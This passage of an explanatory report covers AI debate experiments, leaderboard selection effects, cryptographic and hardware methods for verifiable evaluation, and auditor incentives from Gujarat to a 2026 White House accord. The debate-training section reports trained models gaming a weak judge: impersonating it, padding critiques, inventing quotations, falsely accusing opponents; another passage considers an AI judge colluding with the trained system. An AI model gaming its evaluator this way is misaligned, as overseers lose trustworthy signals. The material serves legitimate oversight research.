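After the sessions, debate was ahead of consultancy by 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 points among sceptics, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. The difference arose because consultancy made the mainstream judges worse. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 39.5 percent of mainstream judges who had begun with the right one kept it, compared with 60.9 percent of sceptics.

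Carro and colleagues divided 507 people among five conditions, with only about a hundred in each. The participants chose between a true and a false statement about a technology most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half started with a false general belief about the technology. One group then chose again after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments.

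Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the judges started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and with so few people, their final score is not clearly above 50 percent. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate can correct false beliefs than that people who have read a debate are reliable judges.

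Combining several people's answers gave better results. Carro and colleagues regrouped the data and took a vote within each group, giving more weight to confident members. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Without the weighting, it rose by about as much, from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. Discussing the debate in a group did not help, since accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent afterwards.

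Judges were right 61.3 percent of the time overall, but 75 percent of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A developer could use only those high-confidence verdicts, but that would mean discarding nearly three quarters of all verdicts.

### AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same kind of task to AI judges. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from judges with no instructions about what to believe.

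| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. The larger models had probably learned most of the facts in training, which left little room for improvement. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed the judges to hold a true or a false general belief, which lowered their initial accuracy to about 50 percent. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10 points and that of GPT-4o by 7, but did not significantly change that of the other three large models. These results are harder to interpret, because the instructions asked the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it if the arguments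 were strong enough.

Larger panels of AI judges did no better than small ones, and discussion could make their verdicts worse. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time but a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. These mixed panels were 61.3 percent accurate before they read the debate, 58.3 percent after reading it, and 64.3 percent after discussion.

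Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weak judge produce better labels for training. A stronger model wrote solutions to programming problems or visual puzzles, and another copy of it acted as the critic. The weaker judge saw each problem and solution and labelled the solution right or wrong. Adding the critic improved the labels in three of five pairings of models, compared with letting the judge hear only from the author. The gains were 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The other two pairings showed no effect.

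In the three pairings where debate worked, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument gave no benefit beyond the critic's first statement. In all three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections instead of checking them. These differences are a promising explanation for when debate works, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

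It does fit the other experiments quite well. The debaters who could read the story had information the judge lacked, as did those Rahman and colleagues supplied with scientific references. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no special sources, so they could offer little to a model that already knew the facts. A very weak judge such as Gemma could learn a lot from them but may be unable to tell which side is right. Carro and colleagues cite similar findings from 2024, in which debate sometimes reduced accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

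How well debate works also depends on the subject, because judges have to be able to check what they hear. A critic can refute a program with a single input that makes it fail, but a debater who says that supersonic aircraft once carried passengers has no comparable way to prove it to the judge. Even so, debate helped people more than it helped most AI judges on those historical questions, perhaps because people knew less to begin with.

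### Training by debate

Kenton and colleagues used debate in the training itself, to protect a weak judge that their model had learned to exploit when trained without debate. One model played both roles, writing solutions to mathematics problems as Alice and criticizing them as Bob. The judge voted eight times on each debate, and each role's reward was its share of the votes. If Alice won six votes, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

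Without Bob, about 90 percent of Alice's answers contained remarks impersonating the judge or an opponent by 30 percent of the way through training. With Bob, such remarks did not come to dominate her answers, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent with Bob, compared with 72.6 percent without him and 77.3 percent when the answer key set the reward. The two-point gain from adding Bob was small, but her accuracy also stayed near its peak, so a developer without an answer key could have stopped training at almost any later point without losing much accuracy.

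However, Bob learned to manipulate the judge too. In early trials, the judge was biased towards long texts, so Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every debate. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting his critiques to 50 to 150 words, but this also made it harder for him to explain subtle errors. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

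In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, accuracy also rose, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. The problems in this experiment were easier, and the model could already solve most of them before training, so the critic had fewer real mistakes to find.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether Bob's knowledge was enough to correct the judge. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions well when they rewarded him for classifying them correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict. So even a debater who knows the truth depends on the judge's ability to recognize it.

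### A judge who wants the wrong side to win

Debate cannot stop a judge who knows which side is right from choosing the other. An honest debater wins 80 percent of the time before a judge who errs at random in a fifth of debates, but never wins before a judge who deliberately chooses the wrong side. Training on that judge's decisions would make both debaters better at defending falsehoods, and stronger debaters would not help because they learn whatever the judge rewards.

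Debate puts pressure on the debaters to answer correctly. In one test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the debater Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but soon learned in training to ignore the instruction because the judge rewarded correct answers more often. The judge receives no reward and faces no opponent, so is under no similar pressure.

The judge in Buhl and colleagues' safety case is an AI model that imitates humans. They consider that it could deliberately misrepresent those humans, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. A developer might use tests to show that the judge is incapable of this, but Buhl and colleagues are not sure this argument would work for a sufficiently capable judge. If it would not, they hope to apply to the judge the same safeguards they want for the debaters, chiefly evidence that a model is not avoiding strategies that would earn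 it a high reward. Nobody yet knows how to obtain such evidence reliably.

Narrowing the dispute makes a dishonest judge easier to catch. A second person can look up the library's version number in a minute and compare it with the verdict. But that person needs an accurate record of the debate, and somebody has to decide which verdicts to recheck. If the developer appoints the judge, keeps the records and chooses the sample, it can keep a dishonest judge from being caught.

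## When the party running the evaluation may cheat

A developer that runs its own evaluation has many chances to cheat. Economists know this problem from auctions, where a seller can break the rules she announced, although they usually assume in their theory that she follows them.

### A bid that nobody made

Suppose the bids in a second-price auction are 100 and 60. The winner should pay the lower bid of 60, but the seller invents a bid of 99 and charges her that instead. She sees only her own bid and the price, both of which would be the same if someone had really bid 99. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call this possibility an "innocent explanation".

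Real sellers do cheat in these ways. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who charged an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. They also cite a report that some online advertising exchanges raise the minimum price after the bids come in.

In their model, the seller speaks to each bidder privately. She can break the rules as long as every bidder is left with an innocent explanation for what they see. An auction is credible if she never gains by doing this. The second-price auction is not credible, but the first-price auction is, because the winner pays their own bid and the seller cannot raise the price by inventing another. But bidders in a first-price auction have to bid less than their true value to make any profit, and how much less depends on what they think their rivals will do.

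An ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, is credible for a different reason. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and one bidder drops out at 60. The seller should then sell to the other bidder for 60. She could instead pretend that the bidder who dropped out is still bidding and let the price rise to 70. But she knows only that the remaining bidder's value is between 60 and 100, so there is a one in four chance that this bidder drops out too and she sells nothing. On average she would get 0.75 × 70 = 52.5, which is less than 60. In the sealed auction she could safely invent a bid of 99 because she had already seen the bid of 100.

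(The ascending auction has to start at the right reserve price, which is 50 here. If the rival dropped out at 30, the seller would gain by pushing the price up to 50.)

| Auction | Each bidder acts only once | Honest bidding is a dominant strategy | The seller gains nothing by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

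Akbarpour and Li prove that no auction can have all three properties while earning the seller as much as possible and charging only the winner. Their proof assumes that bidders know their own values and that these values are drawn independently from one distribution. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) shows that the trade-off gets worse if only the seller knows what the item cost her. The right reserve price then depends on her cost, so she can quote the last bidder a slightly different reserve without arousing suspicion. As a result, even the best first-price auction is no longer credible.

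### The best of ten equal models

Outsiders can see the published score in an AI test but not what produced it, as with the price in the sealed auction. Suppose a developer makes ten equally good variants of a model, tests each one and publishes only the best score. Each score is the model's true ability plus some luck. If the luck is independent and normally distributed, the best of ten scores will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. On a test with 500 questions and a true pass rate of 79 percent, one standard deviation is 1.8 percentage points, so the developer gains almost 3 points. A developer that tested only one model could have gotten the same score by luck, so the score doesn't prove cheating.

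Variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so testing many of them gives a developer fewer independent chances at a high score than the number of variants suggests. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on how similar they are. Outsiders don't know the number of variants or their similarity, so Yang and Chen instead ask how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before a claim lost its statistical support. One model's lead on a public leaderboard lost support if the developer had tested just three. Of 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it, 391 lacked support even without any hidden variants.

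A leaderboard exaggerates the winner's score even when nobody cheats, because the top position tends to go to a model that was both good and lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, when two systems shared the lead with 79.2 percent. They estimate that luck accounted for 0.9 points of that score. Seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than this. They correct for luck by repeatedly drawing random samples of the tasks and ranking the models again. This method requires every model's results on every task, so it cannot correct for model variants that a developer never disclosed.

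### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these comparisons and found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased variants of their models. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Companies did not have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped.

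Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard.

Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use it. It also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. Arena rejected a simulation in the paper, whose results are inconsistent. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and another reports a gain of about 50 points from testing twenty. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical response, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in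 quality, and that helping a company find its best model is part of a leaderboard's job. Arena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in.

Arena is right about the simulation, and fresh votes do remove the luck. But the gain before then is not negligible. The two copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way, which suggests a standard deviation of about 11. The best of ten identical copies would therefore have gained about 17 points, which in the experiment was a difference of four places.

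Fresh votes also don't reveal the missing scores. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's reply skipped this point, since a company that can quietly withdraw its failures has a reason to game the rankings. If one variant writes longer, more flattering answers and voters like them, it will keep its lead however many people vote, and outsiders won't know that the company chose it from 27 candidates because voters liked those answers.

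Arena has since changed its rules. In May 2025 it began marking a score as "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, until the released model had received 2,000 new votes (LMArena, 2025). It also promised to share all the votes behind the leaderboard. Under its newer policy, the score of any model tested before release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive, but Arena mentions releasing only "a fraction of the data" (Arena, 2026). Companies may still test as many private variants as the system can handle, and they alone receive the results. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit of perhaps three variants at a time and for permanent publication of every score.

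Arena also sells detailed evaluations to the companies it ranks, and its annualized revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### Committing to a plan in advance

Akbarpour and Li note that a seller cannot cheat if all bidders announce their bids publicly at the same time. An AI developer could similarly publish everything, but competitors would then get the model, and future models could train on the test questions. Cryptography can prove some facts about a test while keeping the rest secret.

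The safeguard that takes the least computation is a commitment. Before the test, the evaluator writes the questions, the scoring rule and the list of models into a file and adds a long random number. It then publishes the file's hash, a short string of digits computed by a hash function. After the test, it releases the file, and anyone can recompute the hash in a fraction of a second and compare. Nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash under a good hash function, so a match shows that the evaluator has not changed its plan. The random number stops people from discovering the plan early by hashing guesses. For example, if an auctioneer committed to a secret reserve price between 0 and 100 without adding a random number, anyone could find the price by hashing all 101 possibilities.

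An evaluator can cheat by committing to ten different plans and later revealing only the one that worked out best. Auction designers have dealt with the same problem. In a deferred revelation auction, all the bidders first commit to their bids and then reveal them. The seller must commit to any invented bids before she sees the real ones, but she could commit to several, such as 70, 80, 90 and 99, and reveal only the most profitable. The rules therefore require a deposit for each bid, which she loses if she doesn't reveal it. With a large enough deposit, she gains nothing by inventing bids, and honest bidding is still a dominant strategy. The auction avoids Akbarpour and Li's trade-off by using cryptography and a second round. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes later versions that work over any public broadcast channel, although their guarantees hold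 only for some distributions of bidders' values.

AI testing could achieve the effect of the deposit by numbering every commitment in a public register and counting any that the developer doesn't reveal as a failed test. This would work best if an outsider held the test questions, because a developer that had them could practice privately and commit only once it knew it would pass.

Commitments can also keep either side from controlling which cases are rechecked. Suppose a developer has 1,000 verdicts on file and an outside critic wants to recheck one. Each commits to a number between 1 and 1,000, and then both reveal their numbers. They add the two numbers, subtract 1,000 if the total is above 1,000, and recheck the verdict with the resulting number. If either of them chose at random, every verdict is equally likely to be picked, whatever the other did. Whoever reveals second could work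 out the result and then refuse to reveal their number, so the rules have to penalize refusal.

### Proving that secret rules were followed

A commitment eventually requires the evaluator to reveal the file. A zero-knowledge proof lets the evaluator keep the file secret, because it convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A simple version lets someone prove that they know a secret number *x*. They publish *y* = *gˣ*, where *g* is a fixed number and all calculations use remainders after division by a very large prime. Working out *x* from *y* is then too hard for any known computer. The proof goes as follows:

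1. The prover picks a random number *r* and sends *t* = *gʳ*.
2. The verifier flips a coin and asks for either *r* or *r* + *x*.
3. The verifier checks the answer, which should satisfy *gʳ* = *t* in the first case and *gʳ⁺ˣ* = *t* × *y* in the second.

An impostor who doesn't know *x* can prepare for only one of the two requests, so fails half the time. The chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. The verifier learns nothing about *x*, because *r* alone is random and *r* + *x* looks just as random to someone who doesn't know *r*. Provers can replace the coin flips with the output of a hash function, which turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check.

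*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) uses such proofs to run a mechanism whose rules stay secret. It retells a story about the poet Goethe, who wanted to know how much his publisher would pay for a work. Goethe left a secret minimum price with his lawyer, and the publisher had to make an offer without knowing it. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount.

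Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with two messages. In the first, the designer sends a commitment to the rules and a proof that honest reporting is a best choice under them. The participants then report. In the second, the designer announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the reports and the hidden rules. Participants learn no more about the rules than they could have learned through an honest lawyer. The extra computing is modest for anyone who follows the procedure.

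This could fix a problem in Rahman's restaurant, where the owner can cheat the bookkeeper by lying about which nights she took money from the till. If she commits each evening to whether she plans to take money, and later proves that the bookkeeper's pay matches the plan, she can no longer change her story. But she can still commit to taking the money and then leave it in the till, because the proof covers only how the pay was calculated, not what happened in the restaurant. Similarly, a seller can prove that a price follows from the bids without proving that the bids came from real people.

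### Proving a score without releasing the model

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of proof to test scores. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For each test question, the developer then proves that a model with this hash gives a particular answer. A further proof can combine the results, so that the public sees the overall score but not the individual answers. The weights stay secret, although the proof reveals the general type of model.

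Users can also check that the company has not replaced the tested model with a cheaper one. They receive each answer immediately and can later demand proof that the tested model produced it. If a company used the cheaper model for 5 percent of its answers, demanding proof for 59 randomly chosen answers would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the substitution.

The proof shows that a model with this score exists, but not how many others the developer tried. A developer could therefore test ten variants and publish a valid proof for only the highest-scoring one. To prevent this selective reporting, the developer would also have to register every test in advance.

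The main obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. *Verde* (2025) estimates that computing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running the program itself, so an evaluation that costs $100 to run would cost at least $1 million to prove. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) reports 110 to 190 times, but only for the non-linear steps inside a neural network, so the two figures are not directly comparable. South and colleagues demonstrated their method on small models, including a small version of GPT-2. Proofs for language models require especially large amounts of computation because each piece of a word the model writes needs its own proof, though computers can work on these proofs in parallel. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the work further by proving a model's calculations one layer at a time.

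### Sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot look into or change. The chip can also sign a statement about which program is running there, which is called attestation. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test a model when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer sends its model to the sealed area and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted, so the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. The program runs the test without selectively deleting anything, then publishes the result in a public log with the chip's signature and hashes of the model and the test.

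In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the sealed area made the test 2.2 times as expensive as on a similar processor without one. The prototype also had to use ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips that normally run AI models, which raised the total to $5.80 per 100,000 word pieces, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a graphics chip. It wrote fewer than two word pieces per second. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses graphics chips with sealed areas to cost about five times as much as an ordinary test.

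Because memory was limited, the researchers also had to test a compressed version of the model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters. It scored 51.4 percent on a general-knowledge test, while the full version, run on the graphics chip, scored 58.9 percent. Their system can certify that one model is a compressed version of another, but users still have to decide how far test results for the compressed version apply to the full one.

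Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have also found ways to attack such chips, for instance by observing side effects of their calculations or interfering with their memory. Running the test on hardware from several manufacturers makes it harder to pass off a false result, because each user can rely on whichever manufacturer they trust. But it also makes leaks more likely, because an attacker who breaks into any one machine can steal the model and the questions.

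### One honest party among several

In refereed computation, several parties run the same program and a referee settles any disagreement. *Verde* applies this approach to machine learning with a method that works if at least one party is honest, whereas taking the majority result would require most of them to be honest.

*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes the two-party version. Each party can produce a hash of the computer's entire state after any step. If the parties start with the same state and end with different ones, there must be a first step after which their hashes differ. The referee finds that step by comparing hashes and repeatedly halving the disputed stretch, as in a debate about a program, then runs the step to see who was wrong.

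The referee only has to run one step of a program correctly, whereas the judge of a debate has to weigh arguments. *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the approach to deciding which of two models is better.

Using two parties doubles the computation needed for the test, and the hashes add a little more. Refereed computation still needs far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but every party needs a copy of the model, which a company may not want to give to outsiders. The calculation also has to be exactly repeatable. Different chips can add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently, so two honest parties may get different results unless they fix the order first. If all the parties collude to report the same false result, the referee has no disagreement to investigate and won't catch them.

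### Whether the assumptions still hold

| Method | Cost compared with an ordinary test | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | almost no extra cost | Nobody can find two files with the same hash |
| Zero-knowledge proof | at least 10,000 times | Certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve |
| Attestation | 48 times in the prototype, perhaps 5 times on suitable graphics chips | The chip's maker is honest and the chip resists attack |
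| Refereed computation | twice, with two parties | At least one party is honest |

The first two methods, and the signatures that chips use for attestation, depend on problems that no one knows how to solve in a reasonable time. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a well-known assumption of this general kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a logic problem in which a computer looks for values that satisfy a long list of conditions, grows exponentially with the number of variables.

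The result does not break these methods. Cryptography needs problems that are infeasible to solve, and a problem can be infeasible without taking exponential time. For example, mathematicians have known for decades how to factor large numbers in less than exponential time, so cryptographers use numbers long enough that factoring them is still infeasible.

The new algorithm is also poorly suited to attacking a hash function. Finding a file that matches a given 256-bit hash by guessing takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Rewriting the task as a 3-SAT problem produces tens of thousands of variables. If an algorithm needed 2 to the power *N*/log₂ *N* steps for *N* variables, a rate chosen only for illustration, 50,000 variables would take about 2³²⁰⁰ steps, far more than guessing. A fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check would threaten both commitments and zero-knowledge proofs,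 but whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

Many digital signatures, including those Amazon uses for attestation, rely on standard elliptic curves that the US National Security Agency helped create from unexplained "seed" numbers. Some people suspected a hidden weakness. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, which makes a deliberate backdoor much less plausible.

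A large quantum computer would be a more serious threat because it could break elliptic-curve signatures and the secret-exponent proof described earlier. It would do much less damage to hash functions, so evaluators who need a proof to remain convincing for decades should prefer methods that rely only on hashes.

### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

Rival states have an even stronger reason to want proofs that reveal nothing beyond the claim being proved. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe how an inspector could confirm that a country is dismantling real warheads without learning how they are built.

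Both sides accept one object, the template, as a genuine warhead, and the inspector wants to know whether a second object is the same. A beam of neutrons passes through each object onto a grid of detectors, which count the neutrons that get through. The pattern of counts would reveal the warhead's design, so the host country secretly gives each detector a starting count that should bring its total to 1,000. For example, if 300 neutrons should reach a detector behind a genuine warhead, the host starts that detector at 700. A genuine warhead then produces 1,000 at every detector, and the inspector learns only that the objects match. A fake lets through different numbers of neutrons, so some detectors finish above or below 1,000.

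The host could try to load one set of detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector has the host prepare two sets and chooses at random which one to use on the template. A host with a fake has a 1 in 2 chance of guessing wrong, and then both objects produce irregular counts. Its chance of escaping detection five times in a row is 1 in 32. A team including Goldston and Glaser tried a version of the method in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes.

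AI systems are hard to inspect because a state can secretly copy a model or train one on hidden chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. They warn that many of the technical parts do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

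In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A state that joined an agreement to pace development might have to show that its declared chips had not trained a model above an agreed size. It could commit to regular snapshots of its training runs, and inspectors could rerun a randomly chosen stretch between two snapshots.

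Attestation fits this situation less well, because neither China nor the United States has much reason to trust a signature from the other's chips. Refereed computation may suit rivals better. It needs only one honest party, and each state has a strong motive to expose the other's lies. But both states would have to run the same calculation, presumably in a jointly guarded building so that neither could steal the other's model. None of these methods covers undeclared chips, which is a good reason to keep the layers that rely on people.

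### An accurate record of a bad test

These methods can prove that somebody ran a test as stated, but none of them shows that the test was a good one. Suppose a developer writes 500 easy safety questions, commits to them in advance, runs them on sealed hardware and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the model answered every one safely. The developer's claims could all be true even if the model is dangerous.

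South and colleagues call the choice of test data critical, but their proofs take that data as given. Likewise, if an AI judge marks the answers, a proof can show that the judge's program ran correctly, but not that its marks are right. The best judge in Wang's experiment ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers. Proving that the resulting score was computed correctly would have made it look more reliable without making it more accurate.

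Warhead inspectors face this problem with the template. The neutron test shows only that two objects match, so if the template is a fake, every identical fake will pass. Inspectors would therefore want to choose the template themselves, perhaps by picking a missile at random from those on active duty. An AI evaluation has no obvious equivalent. Publishing the questions lets outsiders judge whether they are good, but it also lets developers train on them. Keeping them secret means relying on the competence and good faith of whoever wrote them.

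## Choosing, paying and checking auditors

An outside auditor can write her own questions and look for problems that the developer would rather not find. But if the developer chooses her, pays her and decides what happens to her report, she has a reason to write one it will like. The rules for appointing, paying and re-checking auditors are a mechanism, like the rules for dividing a cake. The best evidence on how to design them comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

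### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants likely to pollute heavily to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, a certified private firm whose staff had to visit three times a year and measure the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The firm sent its report to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator.

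*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audit results unreliable, despite safeguards that looked strong on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, about $480 at the time, although taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

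With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues changed the rules for a random 233 of 473 plants, most of them textile factories. For two years, audits at these plants worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
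3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee was still 45,000.

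The other 240 plants kept the old rules. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare audit accuracy under both sets of rules.

The old system was badly corrupted. For dust in chimney gases, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit, but in the back-checks only 41 percent were. Auditors reported 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent in the back-checks. A reading slightly below the limit attracts less attention than a very low one.

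The table covers all the pollutants together and uses the researchers' estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore eliminated about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39 percent of plants as just under the dust limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

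The improvement came from firms changing how they reported, not from more honest firms taking over the work. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Across both years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it audited a plant under the new rules.

Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, from an average of 191. The legal limit was 30, so a plant could cut its pollution a lot and still exceed the limit, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose.

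Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its power in fewer than 10 percent of cases, but did so in more than 70 percent when pollution was over ten times the limit. The size of the overall effect is somewhat uncertain, because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

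### Which rules made the difference

The experiment tested the new rules as a package because there were too few plants to test each rule separately, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the rules would work alone. For instance, if plants still chose their auditors, an audit firm would benefit from a reputation for leniency even if someone sometimes checked its work.

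The timing of the accuracy bonuses suggests that they made auditors more honest. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules fell from one season to the next. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But all the auditors in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have caused the jump. The evidence for the back-checks is weaker. Audit firms that had recently had a back-check at one of their plants reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realized that somebody might check those too.

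The higher fee alone cannot have been enough to keep auditors honest. The researchers estimate that travelling to a plant and taking the samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees. In the second year, an accurate auditor was paid about 52,500 rupees per audit and so kept about 26,500. An auditor who invented the readings and ended up in the least accurate quarter would have kept the whole 35,000. On these averages, cheating still paid better than honesty, even with the bonuses. Auditors presumably also worried about losing future assignments or their certificates, a possibility Duflo and colleagues raise.

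The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. They warn that the results might fade over time, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. The new rules shifted the need for trust to the colleges, the regulator and whoever draws the lots.

### Auditors under the White House accord

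On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The companies promised internal controls, outside evaluation and oversight by a committee of each company's board. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

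The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to do.

| Date | What each company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor and published a timetable for technical safety controls |
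| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for the controls and, if possible, convened independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

Each company hires its own auditor and, without a common fund, will presumably pay the auditor too. The findings will be read mainly by the board committee, which reviews the company's compliance. The published commitments do not include sharing the findings with the government or the public, and they set no deadline for finishing the audit.

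The standards due in January cover the companies' safety controls, not the auditors. A company could meet them without anyone deciding what qualifications an auditor needs or what other business she may do with the company. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because a company may have to hire an auditor a month before it has the standards she will presumably check it against.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | White House accord |
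|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | Presumably the company |
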